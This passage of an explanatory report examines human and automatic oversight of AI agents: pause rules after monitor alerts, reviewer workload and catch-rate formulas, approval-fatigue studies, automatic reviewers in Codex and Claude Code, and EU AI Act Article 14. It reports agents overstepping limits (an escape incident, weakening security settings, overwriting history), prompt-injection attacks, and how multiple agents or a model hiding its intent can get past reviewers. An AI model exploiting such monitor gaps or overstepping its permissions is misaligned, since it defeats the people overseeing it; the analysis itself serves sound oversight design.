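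| Expect staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of being paged | In place |
| End an evaluation automatically if the paged staff do not respond within a short time | Planned |
| Let staff halt all evaluations of a certain type, or all that use a certain kind of agent | Planned |

The current rules would still allow a lot of activity. If a notification took the full 30 minutes and staff then investigated for another 30, the 40 subagents would complete 4,800 actions after the monitor first flagged the activity. The expected pause is still a real change, because doubt is now a reason to stop the run. It would also have applied on June 27, when staff confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue.

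The planned automatic stop would cover cases where nobody answers the page. OpenAI did not say how long its software would wait before stopping or when the feature would be ready. California alleges a two-hour delay in the September 20 escape, which suggests that a gap remained a month later. In two hours, the 40 subagents would complete 9,600 actions.

An automatic pause is easier to justify than automatic termination, because agents with saved state can resume after a false alarm. Pausing all 40 subagents for 30 minutes loses 20 agent-hours of work. The shop could instead freeze only its payment service when an alert arrives. The agents could then keep reading messages and checking orders, and a false alarm would delay customers' refunds by half an hour.

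## How much a human supervisor can review

Each request a gate holds waits until a person reads it, and one person can read only a limited number an hour. The refund shop may have a few large refunds a day, which its supervisor can easily check. A company with 20 busy agents may have more requests than its staff can read. Reid and colleagues say that one problem with multi-agent systems is that oversight can saturate faster than humans can intervene.

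### Requests, minutes and reviewers

A simple formula estimates how many people a workflow needs:

Reviewers = agents × actions per hour × share escalated × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 agents each take 30 actions an hour, the gate escalates 5% of those actions to a person, and each review takes 3 minutes. The agents take 600 actions an hour, of which 30 need review. Reviewing them takes 90 minutes, so the company needs 1.5 full-time reviewers. With twice as many agents, or reviews that take twice as long, it needs three. If the gate instead escalates only 1% of the 600 actions, the company needs 0.3 reviewers.

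The formula gives an average and leaves no time for breaks. Requests also arrive unevenly. If two reviewers share the queue, a standard queueing model (which assumes random arrivals and review times that vary widely around 3 minutes) gives an average wait of about 4 minutes before a reviewer opens a request. Adding five agents raises the wait to about 22 minutes, even though the two reviewers still have enough time on average to read everything. Reviewers who see the queue growing will probably read faster, so the average review may drop below 3 minutes.

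People who follow their agents' work closely seem to manage far fewer than 20 agents at once. In a test of *ParallelPilot* (2026), a tool for monitoring coding agents, participants ran an average of 3.25 agents at once, about one more than without it. Most participants had little experience running agents in parallel. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor multiple agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure.

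### The share of harmful actions caught

A reviewer can stop a harmful action only if it appears on the channel, the gate escalates it, and the reviewer recognises the problem:

Share caught = share on the channel × share escalated × share recognised

If, for illustration, 90% of harmful actions appear on the channel, 90% of those reach the reviewer, and the reviewer recognises 70% of the ones they see, the reviewer would catch about 57 out of 100 harmful actions. A reviewer who recognised every harmful action they saw would catch 81, because the other 19 would never reach them.

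The multiplication is exact if the company measures each percentage on the actions that passed the previous step. If it measures them separately, it has to assume the steps are independent, so that escalated actions are no easier or harder to recognise than others. The true share is below 57% if the gate mostly escalates complicated requests that people find hard to judge, and above 57% if the gate and the reviewer both catch the obvious cases and miss the disguised ones.

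Escalating more actions can reduce the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch. Suppose the company escalates 10% of actions instead of 5% but hires no more reviewers, so each review gets 1.5 minutes. If the gate now escalates every harmful action on the channel but the hurried reviewers recognise only 60% of them, the share of all harmful actions caught falls to 54%.

### What people do with approval requests

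Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Measuring how well people review requires showing them requests they should refuse.

Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid testers responded to permission requests during a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is called approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

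The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the result to promote its automatic check. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them. Replacing 70% with 13.6% in the detection formula gives 11%.

Many users avoid permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every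 command in the script.

Human involvement also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer without looking for independent evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch a coding agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Each of 36 participants completed six programming tasks with the agent. In two of them, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. Participants had been told that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

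Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects that had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairs, so the difference overstates how much longer a good review takes.

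Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company should therefore choose someone who understands refunds to review refunds, even if a colleague has more experience with agents.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task since the failure. Eleven defects are too few for a precise estimate.

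*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The overall approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

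The agents may have improved, which would make approving more of their code reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They think habit under a growing workload fits the data better, because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, so the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

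Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes the underlying problem for operators of automated industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to check that the automation works. The operator gets little practice at the task but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, the person cannot check each one in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

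More reliable agents can make errors harder for a supervisor to catch. A supervisor who has read 500 correct refund requests has had no practice at spotting a bad one and has little reason to expect one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

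In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that a requirement for human oversight can do harm if people can't meet it. He reviewed 41 policies on government use of algorithms, such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The policies relied on people to catch the algorithms' mistakes, but researchers have found that people often followed bad advice and overrode good advice.

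Green argues that such a policy fails to catch errors and also makes a faulty system easier to adopt, because officials can say that a person makes the final decision. When the system causes harm, that person is blamed instead of the officials who bought it or the company that built it. Green wants institutions to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

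The same could happen to a supervisor who is responsible for 20 agents and has time to read a third of their requests. Better displays may not help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) say the usual step-by-step displays of an agent's work create an "illusion of accountability". They designed a new one and tested it with 12 participants, who found errors faster with it. But the participants' accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

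One reply to Green is that approvals still help if they are rare, well chosen and informed. Microsoft has argued that companies should escalate only uncertain or higher-impact actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Some evidence suggests that people engage more with bigger questions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically.

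However, reducing the number of requests is not enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

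The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of unwanted actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the third group than in the first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

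*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly found in simulations that reducing the number of requests helps only if the remaining ones are those that matter. An attacker may also cause fatigue deliberately by flooding the approver with requests. In the same simulations, this always worked when there was no limit on requests, and still worked about half the time when there was.

An approval request also has to describe what the action will do. Most requests in current products show only a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The shop's supervisor can judge a request better if it shows the order, the amount, the recipient and proof that the coffee machine came back.

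The reply is plausible, but Green's demand for evidence still applies to it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, so a company can't assume their results apply to its own supervisors. It can instead test them as Anthropic did, by mixing faulty requests that cannot take effect into the real ones. If the shop's supervisor catches 14 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 70%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. A few more tests each month would narrow the range and give the supervisor practice.

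### Automatic review before a person

A company can have a second model review escalated actions first, instead of sending every one to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this in Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit certain folders and run commands freely. Before it can act outside the sandbox, a separate agent considers the user's request, the security policy and the action's likely effect, then approves or refuses the action. The reviewing agent gives a reason for each refusal so that the first agent can look for a safer approach.

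Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

At 3 minutes each, reading all 720 requests would take a person 36 hours. Reading the last three takes 9 minutes.

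The automatic reviewer replaces the person only at points where Codex would have asked for approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, it does not give the agent new permissions or check routine actions inside the sandbox. The reviewer therefore cannot see an off-channel route that never triggers an approval request, and neither could the person.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused the agent's action in 90.3% of made-up cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings. It refused 99.3% of actions in three kinds of attack that used hidden instructions. In OpenAI's preliminary test on the July transcripts, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That result is also encouraging, but the agents might have changed their approach if they had been refused.

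Automatic reviewers also make errors. Anthropic reports that the one in Claude Code blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Because the second sample is so small, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked Claude to "clean up" a code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

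Delegation makes consent harder to judge. A subagent receives the coordinator's instructions as if they came from the user, so a reviewer that sees only the subagent's work may think the user authorised everything. Anthropic therefore also checks the task when the coordinator hands it over. It checks the subagent's actions again before the results go back, but at that point it only adds a warning.

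False alarms can bring approval fatigue back. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, a reviewer with Anthropic's error rates would block about 8 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. If it sent every blocked action to a person, about five out of six would be false alarms.

If an automatic reviewer passes its refusals to a person, that person could undo its good decisions. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%, but the testers had approved 800 of those. If the testers' decisions on the blocked commands had been final, only 137, or 13% of all the dangerous commands, would have stayed blocked. A clear warning would probably have made the testers more careful, but the experiment did not test this. Until someone does, it is safer to keep an automatic refusal in force unless the supervisor deliberately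 overrides it.

Adding a person after the automatic check would have helped little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The commands that the check missed also seem to have been harder for people to recognise.

A group of agents has more chances than a single agent to get a dangerous request past a reviewer. Suppose an automatic reviewer misses 10% of dangerous requests and stops an agent after three refusals in a row. One agent that keeps trying has a 27% chance of getting something through. If ten agents each try three times, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%, assuming the attempts are independent. Identical attempts would not be independent, but agents that share what they learn can vary their requests.

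The reviewer may also share the agents' blind spots if it runs on a similar model, as the July investigators found when their AI assistant adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled auto-review into approving commands, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. The shop should therefore keep its fixed rule that a person approves any refund above $500, including the $740 one. An automatic reviewer can read the smaller refunds, which nobody was checking individually.

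### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary refund agent would not normally count as one. The Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

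- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

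These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Article 14 refers to an AI system and has no specific provision for several agents acting at once. A company might use one agent to screen job applications, another to rank the remaining candidates and a third to arrange interviews. A recruiter who sees only the ranking can reverse it, but can't notice that the first agent wrongly rejected someone. Effective oversight seems to require access to the rejected applications as well. A stop button that halts only the ranking agent would not bring the whole workflow to a safe state, because the third agent would keep sending invitations.

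The Article also sets no limit on how many agents or decisions one person may oversee. A company could give its recruiter a good screen, a stop button and training on automation bias, and still send that person 400 decisions an hour. At 3 minutes each, those decisions would need 20 recruiters. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether this counts as effective oversight, but the workload formula would be useful evidence.

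Knowing about automation bias may be the weakest of these protections. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew the automatic checks were incomplete but still missed most of the hidden defects.

The Act goes further for systems that remotely identify people from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people have separately confirmed it. Two people who each independently recognised 70% of false matches would together stop 91%. If each recognised only 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, they would stop about 25%, for twice the work of one reviewer.
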